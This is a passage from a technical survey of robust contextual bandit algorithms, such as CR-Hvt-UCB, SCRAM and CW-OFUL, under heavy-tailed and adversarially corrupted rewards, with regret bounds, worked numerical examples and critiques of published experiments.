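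Wang and colleagues tested Hvt-UCB with two features, 50 actions and 18,000 rounds, averaging over ten runs. The heavy-tailed noise followed a Student t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is barely finite. Hvt-UCB had regret comparable to HEAVY-OFUL's and ran more than 800 times faster. OFUL, which uses ridge regression, did much worse. With Gaussian noise, Hvt-UCB did about as well as OFUL, but a truncation method did worse because it cut off too many ordinary rewards.

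The settings in the heavy-tailed test do not quite match the theorem. Wang and colleagues set ν = 1.31, but for this distribution and their ε = 0.99 the true value is about 4.4, unless they rescaled the noise. The algorithm still performed well, which suggests that it tolerates a noise scale set too low, at least in a problem this small.

Ye and colleagues use Catoni's estimator, which also gives extreme values less weight without discarding them. Their method covers general reward models as well as linear ones.

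### Honest extremes and false rewards together

A threshold that grows with the number of records suits honest extreme rewards but not a steady stream of false ones. Suppose the threshold after n records is τ = ν√n, where ν is the noise scale, and 5% of an action's rewards are false, all in the same direction and beyond the threshold. They shift the estimate by about 0.05τ, which is half a noise scale after 100 records and five noise scales after 10,000, so the estimate gets worse as data accumulate.

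*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) observed failures of this kind in bandits without contexts. It tested corruption rates of 0, 3 and 5%, with false rewards averaging 100 for two actions and −1,000 for the third. Robust algorithms tuned for heavy tails without corruption had regret that grew in proportion to T. A learner that also used Huber's estimator, with different parameters and confidence intervals, had the lowest regret of the algorithms tested. Tuning cannot solve the problem entirely, because every convex loss fails in some cases when a fixed share of rounds is corrupted.

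If the total corruption C grows more slowly than T, a Huber method can handle both extreme honest rewards and corrupted ones. *Corruption-Robust Variance-aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Yu, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents GAdaOFUL, an algorithm that combines adaptive Huber regression with protection against corruption. It also covers rewards that are a nonlinear function of the features, such as click probabilities. Its regret bound has one term that grows with the square root of the total noise variance and another proportional to the corruption level. The algorithm needs noise with finite variance, and it refits on all past records in every round.

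Tani and Futami removed both limitations by adding a corruption term to the scale σₜ in Hvt-UCB. Each round of their algorithm, CR-Hvt-UCB, has five steps:

1. Choose an action by the usual optimistic rule, using the V of the previous round.
2. Set σₜ to the largest of four numbers: the noise scale νₜ; 1/√T; a multiple of the chosen action's confidence width; and √C times the square root of that width, divided by κ^(1/4), where κ is of order d up to logarithms.
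3. Compute the threshold τₜ from the formula above.
4. Add xₜxₜᵀ/(ασₜ²) to V, with α = 8.
5. Take the clipped step and move the estimate back into the allowed range if necessary.

Each record's weight is proportional to 1/σₜ². The third number in step 2 comes from Hvt-UCB and keeps the estimate's own error well within the threshold. The fourth is based on the confidence weight from corruption-robust ridge regression. It limits the total shift that corrupted rewards can cause to about √κ, the same order as the effect of ordinary noise.

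The threshold does little against moderate corruption. In the walking example, it exceeds 2,700 steps after about nine messages. If a band left on a bedside table then records 0 steps instead of 2,000, the error is within the threshold and the loss does not reduce its influence. The proof relies on σₜ rather than clipping to limit the damage from such errors.

The time per round does not grow with the number of past rounds. Updating the inverse of V takes on the order of d² operations, and moving the estimate back into range takes on the order of d³. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) also combines mirror descent with confidence weights to handle corruption. It covers rewards that are nonlinear in the features and have noise whose size varies from round to round.

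### What the regret bound promises

If the learner knows only one noise scale ν that holds for every round, the regret of CR-Hvt-UCB is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

d · T^(1/(1+ε)) + d · T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · max(1, C)

With ε = 1 this is d√T + dC, which matches the best order known for noise with thin tails. With ε = 0.4 it is dT^0.714 + dT^0.214·C. The table shows both terms for d = 10 and C = 100, omitting constants and logarithms.

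| Rounds | Term | ε = 1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Noise | 707 | 4,390 |
| 5,000 | Corruption | 1,000 | 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | Noise | 10,000 | 193,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Corruption | 1,000 | 19,300 |

If average rewards lie between −1 and 1, a learner can lose at most 2 per round, or 10,000 over 5,000 rounds. For ε = 0.4, the bound's two terms add up to more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing over 5,000 rounds. It is informative over a million rounds, where the worst possible loss is 2 million. Heavy tails also slow learning. Cutting the average noise loss per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds when ε = 1 and about 3,200 times as many when ε = 0.4.

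The same false rewards do more damage under heavy tails because the learner needs a larger β, which multiplies every term in the bound. Corruption up to about √T, or 71 units over 5,000 rounds, does not change the order of the bound for any ε.

The learner needs ε and upper limits on ν and C in advance. Its regret bound grows with the assumed limit on C, even if the actual corruption is smaller, and no longer holds if the actual corruption is larger. If the assumed limit grows as fast as T^0.786, the bound for ε = 0.4 grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing. *(ε, U)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* proves that, in bandits without contexts, a learner that has to adapt to an unknown ε and an unknown limit on the moment cannot match the regret guarantee of one that knows them.

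The constants in the proof are also too large to use directly. For d = 10, T = 5,000 and ε = 1, the formulas give a β above 30,000 and a threshold of at least about 700 times σₜ. With these values, the learner would choose almost at random for all 5,000 rounds, and the threshold would almost never clip a reward. The simulations probably used much smaller constants.

### What the simulations found

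Tani and Futami compared CR-Hvt-UCB with GAdaOFUL on problems with ten features. In each round the learner chose among 20 random vectors of length 1, and the true weight vector also had length 1. They averaged the results over ten runs of 5,000 rounds each, with a corruption level of either 0 or 100. In the corrupted runs, the adversary reversed the sign of the chosen action's average reward from the start until it had used up its budget, which takes roughly 90 to 200 rounds in this problem.

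With Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3, the two algorithms had similar regret at both corruption levels. CR-Hvt-UCB ran several orders of magnitude faster, as expected from its constant computation per round.

The other test used noise from a Pareto distribution with shape 1.5 and a minimum of 1. Its variance is infinite, but its moments below order 1.5 are finite, so Tani and Futami set ε to 0.4. GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, even without corruption. CR-Hvt-UCB's regret grew more slowly with and without corruption, though corruption increased it.

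The Pareto test may not meet the theorem's requirement that the noise average zero. The distribution has a mean of 3, and Tani and Futami do not mention subtracting it. They state that the moment of order 1.4 is 15, which is the exact value for the original distribution. Subtracting the mean would lower the moment to about 13.3, but 15 would still be a valid upper limit, so we cannot tell from this figure whether they subtracted it.

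Without the shift, every action would earn an extra 3 on average, while the true average rewards lie between −1 and 1. Because the model has no constant term to absorb the extra reward, the learner would attribute it to the features of the actions it had been choosing and then favour similar actions. In that case, GAdaOFUL's poor result could come from this bias as well as from the heavy tails. The comparison under Student-t noise does not have this problem, so the evidence for equal regret and a large gain in speed is stronger than the evidence for an advantage under infinite variance.

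The tests also include neither a weighted ridge learner without the Huber loss nor a Huber learner without the corruption term, so they do not show how much each defence contributes.

### The gap to the lower bound

Shao and colleagues proved a regret lower bound of order dT^(1/(1+ε)) for linear bandits with heavy tails, and for several years researchers believed this was the best possible regret. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025) point out in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the lower bound's construction lets the noise moment grow with d. The upper bounds assume a constant moment, so the lower bound does not apply to the same problem. With a constant moment, the same construction gives only d^(ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)).

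They prove a stronger lower bound of d^(2ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)). Their construction uses d pairs of features. In each pair, one weight is twice the other, and the learner has to find out which is larger. Rewards are nearly always zero, and the weights affect only how often a large reward occurs. With ten pairs, ε = 0.4 and a million rounds, the large reward is about 720 and occurs at most about once in 10,000 rounds, so the learner has to identify the larger weight in all ten pairs from about 100 large rewards or fewer.

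Tajdini and colleagues also give an algorithm with a better upper bound, of order d^((1+3ε)/(2(1+ε)))·T^(1/(1+ε)). The algorithm eliminates actions in phases and plans which ones to sample in each. All the bounds grow with T at the same rate and differ only in how they depend on d. The table gives the factor that multiplies T^(1/(1+ε)) when d = 10.

| Bound | ε = 1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, older construction with constant moment | 3.2 | 1.9 |
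| Lower bound, Tajdini and colleagues | 10 | 3.7 |
| Upper bound, Tajdini and colleagues | 10 | 6.1 |
| Upper bound, Huang, Wang, and Tani and Futami | 10 | 10 |

The gap between the Huber methods' bound and the lower bound closes when rewards have finite variance. At ε = 0.4, the Huber methods' bound is 2.7 times the lower bound for ten features and about 7 times for a hundred. The elimination algorithm narrows the gap, but it needs a fixed set of actions, so it does not cover problems where the context changes the available actions each round. In that general setting, dT^(1/(1+ε)) is still the best rate anyone has proved.

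## A fixed share of corrupted rounds: where convex losses fail and what replaces them

The regret guarantees of the Huber bandits become useless when the total corruption C grows as fast as the number of rounds. Faulty sensors cause this, because a wristband that keeps failing in 5% of rounds adds corruption at a steady rate. Chen and colleagues study this case. In their model, after the learner chooses an action, the reward is corrupted with probability η, independently in each round. If it is corrupted, an adversary who knows the context, the action and the history picks any number for the learner to see. Otherwise, the learner sees the uncorrupted reward.

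No learner can bring its average loss per round to zero in this setting, because the adversary can make two actions look identical, as with the two headlines earlier. If the rewards are normally distributed, the gap in mean reward that the adversary can hide is proportional to ησ. For η = 5% and σ = 0.1, the gap is about 0.013. The learner can't tell which action is better, so in at least one of the two cases it loses at least half the gap per round on average.

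### Range and noise

Let R be the largest size of a true average reward and σ the scale of the noise. A learner that knows R can clip every reward to the range from −R to R, so a false reward is off by at most about 2R. Least squares on the clipped rewards can still be wrong by about 2ηR, while the unavoidable error is only of order ησ.

The difference hardly matters when R and σ are similar. In Zhu's HeartSteps simulator, the noise is as large as a rested user's average reward, so clipping alone would come close to the best possible result. Chen and colleagues consider problems where R is much larger than σ, such as a robot arm whose actions need very different amounts of torque but have nearly certain outcomes. If R is 100 times σ, the error of clipped least squares can be about 200 times ησ.

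Earlier guarantees contain this factor R. For bandits without contexts, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives a regret of order ηT plus the usual regret from learning when each round is corrupted with probability η. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 5%, the ηT term is on the order of 0.05 per round, however small the noise. According to Chen and colleagues, the regret bound for Kapoor's linear bandit also has an extra factor R. Ye and colleagues remove most of the dependence on the range for heavy-tailed rewards, but their setting has no adversary.

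### A limit on every convex loss

No convex loss can remove the factor R. Chen and colleagues prove that for any convex loss, including Huber, absolute and squared error, there is a problem in which the best fit has a mean squared error of order η³Rσ, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable error is of order η²σ², so the convex fit does worse than necessary once R/σ is well above 1/η. With 5% corruption, this means a range well above 20 times the noise.

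Their example has one feature and σ = 1. The feature equals 1 in nearly all records and −R in a tiny share, η/(10R). The true weight is zero, so uncorrupted rewards are pure noise. When the coin allows corruption, the adversary reports a reward of R + 1 on the common records and leaves the rare ones unchanged.

A record's pull on the fitted weight is its feature times the slope of the loss. The slope of a convex loss never falls as the error grows, and the false rewards have the largest errors, so a convex loss cannot give them a smaller slope than the other records. The rare records have a large feature, but they are so few that their combined pull is at most about a tenth of that of the false rewards. The uncorrupted common records have to balance the rest, which moves the weight by an amount of order η. The prediction is then off by about η on common records and ηR on rare ones. Squaring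 ηR and multiplying by the share of rare records gives an error of order η³R.

The table shows this calculation for η = 10%, with the weight restricted to between −1 and 1. The unavoidable order, η²σ², is 0.01 in every row.

| Range R | Rare records | Absolute error: fitted weight | Absolute error: mistake on rare records | Absolute error: mean squared error | Least squares: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
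| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.126 | 12.6 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.126 | 126 | 0.17 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 1,257 | 1.6 | 101 |

The absolute loss does much better than least squares, but its error still grows with R. The theorem depends on rare records with extreme features. When the features are spread more evenly, as in a bell curve, Huber regression achieves the best possible order of error.

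The theorem does not cover the capped loss, which is not convex. In the example with R = 100, the algorithm of Zhu's group starts from a least-squares weight of about 5, and the boxplot rule drops records with errors above about 8. The errors are 96 for the false rewards and about 505 for the rare records, so the critic drops both. It then refits on the common records, gets a weight near zero and restores the rare records. This works because the common records also determine the weight. The capped loss has no guarantee that holds for all problems, and it can permanently discard every record of a rare context.

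### Reweighting that keeps every context

Chen and colleagues' method, SCRAM, also alternates between fitting and reweighting, but it limits what the reweighting can remove. Let uᵢ be the weight of record i, between 0 and 1.

1. Start with all model weights θ at zero.
2. With θ fixed, choose the uᵢ that minimise Σ uᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)², subject to two limits. The uᵢ must add up to at least (1 − η − α)n, and the removed records must satisfy the spectral constraint below.
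3. With the uᵢ fixed, refit θ by weighted least squares, keeping its length at most R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective hardly falls.

The spectral constraint is

Σ (1 − uᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ ⪯ η Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + αnI

where ⪯ means that the inequality holds in every direction of feature space. In any direction, the reweighting may remove at most a share η of the information, plus a small allowance α of order √(η log(d/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The truly honest records satisfy this constraint with high probability, because the coin strikes all contexts at the same rate.

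Suppose the walking app has sent 1,000 messages, 100 of them on cold days, and uses one indicator feature for mild days and one for cold days. With η = 10%, δ = 5% and constants set to one, the reweighting can remove about 29 cold-day messages, 10 because of the share η and 19 because of the allowance. With only 20 messages, two of them on cold days, the allowance alone is 2.7, so the reweighting can remove both. The constraint protects a rare context only after the learner has seen it often enough.

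With indicator features like these, step 2 only requires sorting the records and dropping those with the largest errors, up to a limit in each group and a limit overall. For general features, step 2 is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a matrix constraint.

The capped critic can stop at a bad fit, but every point at which SCRAM stops has a small error if η is below one third. In each direction, corruption spoils about a share η of the information, and the reweighting removes at most about another η. The remaining honest records pull the fit towards the truth with a strength of about 1 − 2η. False records that keep their weight cannot have large errors overall, because the reweighting would have dropped them and kept honest records instead, so they can pull the other way with a strength of at most about η. The net pull is about 1 − 3η, which is positive for η below one third.

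If a third of the records follow a different linear model, the alternation can get stuck in a local minimum where the weights keep all the corrupted records and count each uncorrupted one by half. For contamination between one third and one half, Chen and colleagues use a sum-of-squares relaxation, a much larger semidefinite program that does not have these local minima. One half is the limit for any method, as it was for TORRENT.

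On past data, SCRAM's typical prediction error is of order ησ√log(1/η), plus terms that vanish as data accumulate. With η = 5% and σ = 0.1, the first term is 0.0087. If the noise in the uncorrupted rounds has only finite variance, the method treats its extreme values as corruption, and the error rises to order σ√η, or 0.022.

### Turning the regression into a bandit learner

A bandit has to predict before it sees a reward, and its choices affect which features it sees next. Chen and colleagues therefore wrap SCRAM in an online procedure. The learner predicts with one set of weights while it collects a batch of records, then compares these predictions with SCRAM's fit to the batch. If they are close, it keeps its weights. Otherwise, the comparison gives a plane that separates the current weights from the true ones. The learner discards all candidate weights on the same side as its current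 ones and chooses new weights from the rest. Its weights do not need to be accurate in directions it has not visited.

The remaining step comes from Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, who show how to turn any online regression method into a contextual bandit. Their algorithm, SquareCB, predicts the reward of each action in the current context and finds the best one. It chooses every other action with probability

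1 / (K + γ · gap)

where the gap is how far that action's prediction falls below the best one, and it gives the remaining probability to the best action. In any round, the expected regret is at most γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error, plus 2K/γ. A large γ reduces the cost of exploration but makes prediction errors more expensive, so γ should be larger when the regression is more accurate.

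Corruption keeps the prediction error from vanishing, so γ stops growing and exploration never ends. With η = 5%, K = 5 and σ = 0.1, γ levels off at about 517 if the constants in the regression bound are one. The algorithm then chooses an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best with probability 1.8%, one that looks 0.01 worse with probability 9.8%, and one that ties with probability 20%.

For η below one half, the resulting regret is, up to a constant, at most

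ησ√(K log(1/η)) per round

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. For the same values this is 0.05 × 0.1 × √(5 × 3.0) = 0.019 per round, or about 194 over 10,000 rounds. R does not appear in this term. For η above one quarter, the term also carries a factor of 2η/(1 − 2η), which is 4 at 40% corruption and 9 at 45%.

R does appear in the other terms, which shrink very slowly per round because the largest grows as T^(11/12) in total. With R = 1, ten features and all constants set to one, they add up to about 2.3 per round after a million rounds. The largest possible loss is 2 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing at that point. These terms fall below 0.019 per round only after more than 10²¹ rounds. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in the long run, but it gives no assurance for an app with 210 decisions per user or even for a busy website.

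### Two adversaries that no method can handle

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can't choose which rounds are corrupted. Suppose 5% of days are icy, sending a message on an icy day is worth either +R or −R, and staying silent is worth 0. An adversary that can pick any 5% of rounds can falsify the rewards on exactly the icy days. The learner then never sees a true reward for sending a message on an icy day, and it loses R on each one if it guesses wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that under such an adversary every regression method has a mean squared error of at least order ηR², even with one feature and no noise.

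The guarantee also assumes that contexts are correct. Suppose coin flips still decide which rounds are corrupted, but the adversary can change the context as well as the reward. In 1,000 rounds with 50 icy days, about 50 rounds are corrupted, and 47 or 48 of those fall on ordinary days. The adversary relabels these as icy and reports a reward of −R. If the true value is +R, the log contains about as many forged icy days as real ones, and no method can tell which are which. The same lower bound of ηR² applies.

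Real faults can break both assumptions. In HeartSteps, the context includes recent step counts from the same wristband that measures the reward, so one fault can corrupt both. Faults also cluster, as with the Fitbits that missed steps mainly at slow walking speeds. The guarantee allows the fault rate to vary between contexts, because the adversary may leave a reward unchanged when the coin comes up heads. But η must then be the highest rate in any context. If a band misses half of all slow walks, η is one half and the guarantee no longer holds, even if slow walks are rare.

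Guarantees in terms of C, such as He and colleagues', allow regret to grow with C, so they can cover an adversary who chooses which rounds to corrupt. *Taming the Monster Every Context* also covers an adversary who changes contexts, in at most C rounds. Neither result contradicts the impossibility proofs, because C grows in proportion to T when a fixed share of rounds is corrupted.

Corrupted contexts are manageable if the honest features follow a bell curve, because then no direction depends on a few rare records. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reaches an error of order ησ in almost linear time. When the learner does not know how the features vary together, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes the best trade-off between accuracy and sample size as open. One earlier polynomial-time method needs on the order of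 d²/η² records, or about 40,000 for ten features and 5% corruption. A bandit can rarely assume that its features follow a bell curve, because it collects them through its own choices.

### Cost, code and follow-up work

Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody appears to have published an implementation of their bandit learner. It runs in polynomial time but still needs a lot of computation, because it reruns SCRAM after every round and each pass of SCRAM solves a semidefinite program. For 1,000 records, ten features, R = 1 and σ = 0.1, the proof's upper bound is about 100 million passes, although far fewer would probably be enough in practice. The sum-of-squares version is infeasible at this size, because a direct implementation would need a matrix with more than 10¹¹ distinct entries.

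The missing code is typical of the field. *A spectral algorithm for robust regression with subgaussian rates* (2020) notes that polynomial-time robust estimators usually come without efficient code, and provides code for regression. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) also releases code for a related reweighting method and tests it on 600 synthetic ten-dimensional observations. Neither is a bandit algorithm, but both could be starting points for one. For a bandit with a few discrete contexts, the sorting version of step 2 would be simple to add to a capped critic, though it has no published test either.

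For bandits without contexts, *CRIMED* (2023) gives upper and lower regret bounds when a fraction of the rewards contains errors of any size. For regression, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* that an error of order ησ is not always the best possible. They assume correct, normally distributed features and false rewards in a random share η of records. Their result contradicts a 2020 lower bound by Geoffrey Chinot, whose proof they identify as wrong.

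They rely on the records with the largest features. A false reward that shifts a prediction by a given amount shifts the weight by that amount divided by the feature, so corruption does less harm when the feature is large. With one feature, they keep only the records whose feature exceeds a threshold and fit those by absolute error. The same selection would help in Chen and colleagues' example against convex losses, where the rare records with feature −R are the best evidence about the weight.

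With p features and n records, the part of the error due to corruption falls from ησ to about ησ/√log(nη²/p + e). For ten features, 5% corruption and a million records, this reduces it by a factor of 2.4, and a trillion records would raise the factor only to 4.4. With many features, the estimator is infeasible to compute because it has to search over all directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error of smaller order than ησ, by proving this for two broad classes of algorithms that cover many known techniques.

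## Weighting observations by the learner's confidence

Capped, trimmed and Huber estimates use the reward itself to set each record's weight. Jiafan He and colleagues set the weight before the reward arrives, based on how certain the learner's estimate for the chosen action already is. Their regret bound, unlike SCRAM's, also covers an adversary who picks which rounds to corrupt.

### What a wider confidence set costs

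Corruption can add an error of order C to the ridge estimate, so the obvious remedy is to add C to the multiplier β. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) did this in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* for problems where the available actions change every round.

This remedy raises the regret bound because β affects every round. If β covers the error, no action's true value exceeds its score. The chosen action has the highest score, so the loss in a round is at most 2β times that action's width. The squared widths of the chosen actions add up to about d over all rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, because trying a poorly known action makes its value better known. The widths therefore add up to at most about √(dT), and regret is at most of order β√(dT).

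With β of order σ√d, this gives the usual σd√T. Adding C to β adds C√(dT) to the bound, even if the adversary changed only three rewards. Zhao and colleagues' bound is slightly larger, of order Cd√T when the noise has constant size, because their β contains C√d. Their algorithm also gives more weight to rewards with a smaller known noise variance, which shrinks the bound when most rewards have little noise.

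The table compares the extra regret from widening with that from the weights of He and colleagues, for ten features and a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithms. Without corruption, the regret bound is 10,000. If average rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2 million.

| Corruption level C | Wider confidence set, C√(dT) | Confidence weights, dC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31,600 | 100 |
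| 100 | 316,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,160,000 | 10,000 |

### Limiting what one record can do

Corrupting a reward by cᵢ moves the estimate, in the norm defined by Vₜ, by at most |cᵢ| times the confidence width of the chosen action in that round. Adding all of C to β assumes the worst case, in which every corrupted reward belongs to an action the learner knows nothing about, but a false reward for a familiar action moves the estimate much less.

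He and colleagues therefore give each record the weight

wₜ = min(1, α / √(xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ))

where α is a threshold. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), repeats four steps in each round:

1. Compute Vₜ = λI + Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ and θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ wᵢxᵢrᵢ from the past records.
2. Choose the action with the highest xᵀθ̂ₜ + β√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).
3. Set the weight wₜ from the width of the chosen action.
4. Observe the reward and store it with that weight.

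The weight never changes afterwards, so the learner can update the two sums without rereading old records.

Weight times width is never more than α. Each false reward therefore shifts the estimate by at most α|cᵢ|, and all of them together by at most αC. Later records only enlarge Vₜ, which reduces the shift further. The noise is no harder to control than before, because the learner fixes each weight before the noise occurs and no weight exceeds 1. The multiplier that covers the whole error is

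β = σ√(d ln((1 + T/λ)/δ)) + S√λ + αC

for features of length at most 1, where S is an upper limit on the length of θ and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

He and colleagues set the threshold α = (σ√d + S√λ)/C. This makes αC equal to σ√d + S√λ, so corruption at most doubles β, however large C is. When C = 0, the threshold is infinite, every weight is 1, and the algorithm is ordinary OFUL.

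A large C instead makes the learner take longer to give records full weight. With a single feature equal to 1, λ = 1 and α = 0.3, the eighteenth record is the first to get full weight. If C is ten times as large, α falls to 0.03, and the first record to get full weight comes after more than 2,100 others.

### Why regret grows as d√T + dC

The proof splits the rounds by weight. In full-weight rounds, the usual argument applies. The matrix Vₜ includes all the full-weight records, so the widths are no larger than they would be with those records alone, and they sum to at most about √(dT). Multiplying by a β of order σ√d gives a regret bound of order σd√T for these rounds.

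In the other rounds the weight is α divided by the width, so the width equals the weighted squared width divided by α. The weighted squared widths add up to about d, by the same argument as before, so the widths in these rounds add up to at most about d/α, with no factor of √T. With β of order σ√d and α of order σ√d/C, these rounds contribute dC to the regret.

The second step depends on the exact form of the weight. A cruder proof that replaces every weight with the smallest one brings back the C√(dT) term.

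Neither term can shrink by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, because of known lower bounds of order d√T and dC, the second from Bogunovic et al. (2021). He et al. also prove a smaller upper bound, of order d²/Δ + dC, for problems in which the best action always beats the others by at least Δ. With ten features and Δ = 0.2, the first term is 500 for any number of rounds, up to constants and logarithms.

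The guarantee is weak for short runs. HeartSteps has 210 decision points per user, so with ten features d√T is about 145, while the largest possible loss is 420. Even with all constants equal to one, the bound exceeds that maximum once C is greater than about 27.

The bound is also weak when faults never stop. If a sensor errs by 0.5 in 5% of rounds, C grows by 0.025 per round, and with ten features the bound allows a loss of 0.25 per round indefinitely. The same applies if the linear model is slightly wrong. He et al. treat an error of up to ε in every round as corruption with C = εT, which gives a term of dεT. Specialised methods reach √d·εT, about a third of that for ten features. He et al. leave open whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate for both corruption and model error.

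The learner needs an upper limit on C to set α, and the guarantee fails if the true corruption exceeds that limit.

### The five rewards again

In the five-reward example, the learner received −4.5 instead of 0.5 as action A's last reward, so C = 5. Action B returned 0.3 every time. With d = 2 and a noise scale of 1, σ√d/C is 0.28, which is close to the α = 0.3 used here. With λ = 1, A's records get these weights:

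| Reward of A | Width before the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.877 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.780 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.43 |
| −4.5 | 0.638 | 0.47 |

The false reward has the largest weight because it arrived last, when uncertainty about A was lowest. The estimate for A is therefore −0.47, slightly worse than the −0.42 from plain ridge regression. B's estimate is 0.20, and both widths are 0.585.

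The learner recovers because of the allowance for corruption. Adding αC = 1.5 to the earlier β of 1 gives 2.5, so the range for A runs from −1.94 to 0.99 and includes the true value of 0.5. A scores 0.99 and B scores 1.66, so the learner chooses B thirteen more times, until B's score falls below A's, and then returns to A. Without the allowance, A's score would be 0.11. B's score never falls below 0.3, so the learner would never try A again.

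The next table shows how much each learner loses over the following thousand rounds if every reward equals its true mean. The second learner uses unweighted ridge regression and adds all of C to β, as the proof for that method requires.

| Learner | β | Score of A after ten rounds | Loss over 1,000 more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, no allowance | 1 | −0.01 | 200 |
| Ridge, allowance C | 6 | 2.03 | 42 |
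| Confidence weights, allowance αC | 2.5 | 0.99 | 16 |

The weights matter most when corruption comes early. Suppose A's first reward is −4.5. A ridge learner with β = 2.5 then estimates A's reward at −2.25 and gives A a score of −0.48, so it never returns to A. The weighted learner gives the same reward a weight of 0.3, so it estimates A's reward at −1.04, gives A a score of 1.15, and returns to A after trying B thirteen times.

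### A weight that ignores the reward

The weight wₜ is computed from the features of the chosen action and the matrix Vₜ, which is built only from earlier features and weights. A reward of −4.5, 0.5 or 450 in the same round would therefore get the same weight. This is the main difference from defences that look for outliers.

An adversary therefore gains nothing by making false rewards look plausible. The capped critic kept a false reward of 0.2 and dropped an uncorrupted 0.6 because the 0.6 was further from the first fit. Confidence weighting cannot make this mistake because the weight does not depend on the reward. When one message in ten leads to a 3,000-step walk, the walk gets the same weight as any other reward would have in that round, so the estimated average is not biased against it. A bad starting fit does no harm either, because the learner never refits to decide which records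 to keep.

However, the method does not give a reward less weight for being obviously wrong. If A's last reward had been −450, its weight would still be 0.47 and the estimate would be −72. The learner could recover only if it had assumed a C of at least 450, which would make α tiny and learning very slow. Where rewards have a known range, clipping them to that range first limits how much each false reward can add to C.

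The estimate also stays wrong until uncorrupted rewards dilute the corrupted one, so the method needs a learner that uses the confidence widths to explore. Lei and colleagues' actor does not. With confidence weights, its critic would still estimate A to be 0.67 worse than B, and the actor would still choose A with a probability of 23%, as it did with plain ridge regression. A capped critic would correct the estimate itself.

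Some methods combine the two kinds of defence: Tani and Futami build the confidence weight into the scale of their Huber learner.

### Clicks and counts

A linear model suits step counts better than clicks, whose average must stay between 0 and 1. Generalised linear models handle this by passing the weighted sum xᵀθ through a curve μ, so the average reward is μ(xᵀθ). For clicks, μ is usually the S-shaped logistic curve. Its slope at a click rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.02 at a rate of 2%. Where the curve is flat, even a large change in θ barely changes the click rate, so a record there gives little information about θ.

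Kim and colleagues' algorithm accounts for this when it computes the width. It replaces Vₜ with a matrix H, and each record contributes to H in proportion to the slope of the curve at the current estimate.

Their algorithm also allows for rewards of different precision. A reward may be the click rate over n impressions, whose variance is n times smaller than that of a single click. A learner without corruption would count such a record n times. Kim and colleagues count it

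min(n, α / √(xᵀH⁻¹x))

times. Suppose α = 0.3 and the width is 0.05. A click rate over 1,000 impressions then counts as 6 impressions instead of 1,000. The cap is necessary because an adversary who controls the reporting can falsify the average of a large batch as easily as a single click.

Like Hvt-UCB, the algorithm takes one mirror-descent step per round instead of refitting to all the data, which also simplifies the proof. In a nonlinear model, the matrix depends on the estimate, which changes every round. With refitting, the proof would involve comparing an old weight, computed with an old matrix, with a much later estimate. With one step per round, the weight, matrix and estimate all come from the same round.

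The regret bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

d√(Σ gₜsₜ) + d²κg + d(1 + κ)C

where gₜ is 1/n for a batch of n impressions, sₜ is the slope at the best action in round t, g is the largest gₜ, and κ is one divided by the smallest slope anywhere in the problem. Earlier robust methods for these models multiply the main term by κ. When the best actions lie on the flattest part of the curve, the new bound's main term is smaller by a factor of κ^1.5.

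Suppose the best headline always has a 2% click rate, the learner has ten features, and it chooses a headline for each of a million impressions. Then κ is at least 51. The first term is 1,400, the older methods' main term is about 510,000, and the second term is 5,100. Corrupting 10 clicks adds 5,200, and corrupting 100 adds 52,000. The best possible result is 20,000 clicks, so the learner cannot lose more than that. The bound therefore guarantees nothing against 100 false clicks.

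This weakness is partly real, since Kim and colleagues construct a two-action case in which their algorithm's regret grows as κC. Suppose one headline draws clicks half the time and the other 2% of the time, and an adversary erases every click on the worse one. The adversary needs about 5,000 tries of that headline to erase 100 clicks. The run of zeros pushes the estimate onto the flat part of the curve, where each further zero adds almost nothing to H. The width stays large, and the confidence set still contains weights that would make the headline the better one, so the optimistic learner keeps choosing it even though it never gets a click. If this lasted for all 5,000 tries, the learner would miss 2,400 clicks by not showing the better headline.

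Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dC for these models, so a factor of κ separates the two bounds. They do not know whether another algorithm could remove this factor. They also simulate how the algorithm responds to corruption, varying noise and varying slope.

### Any class of reward models

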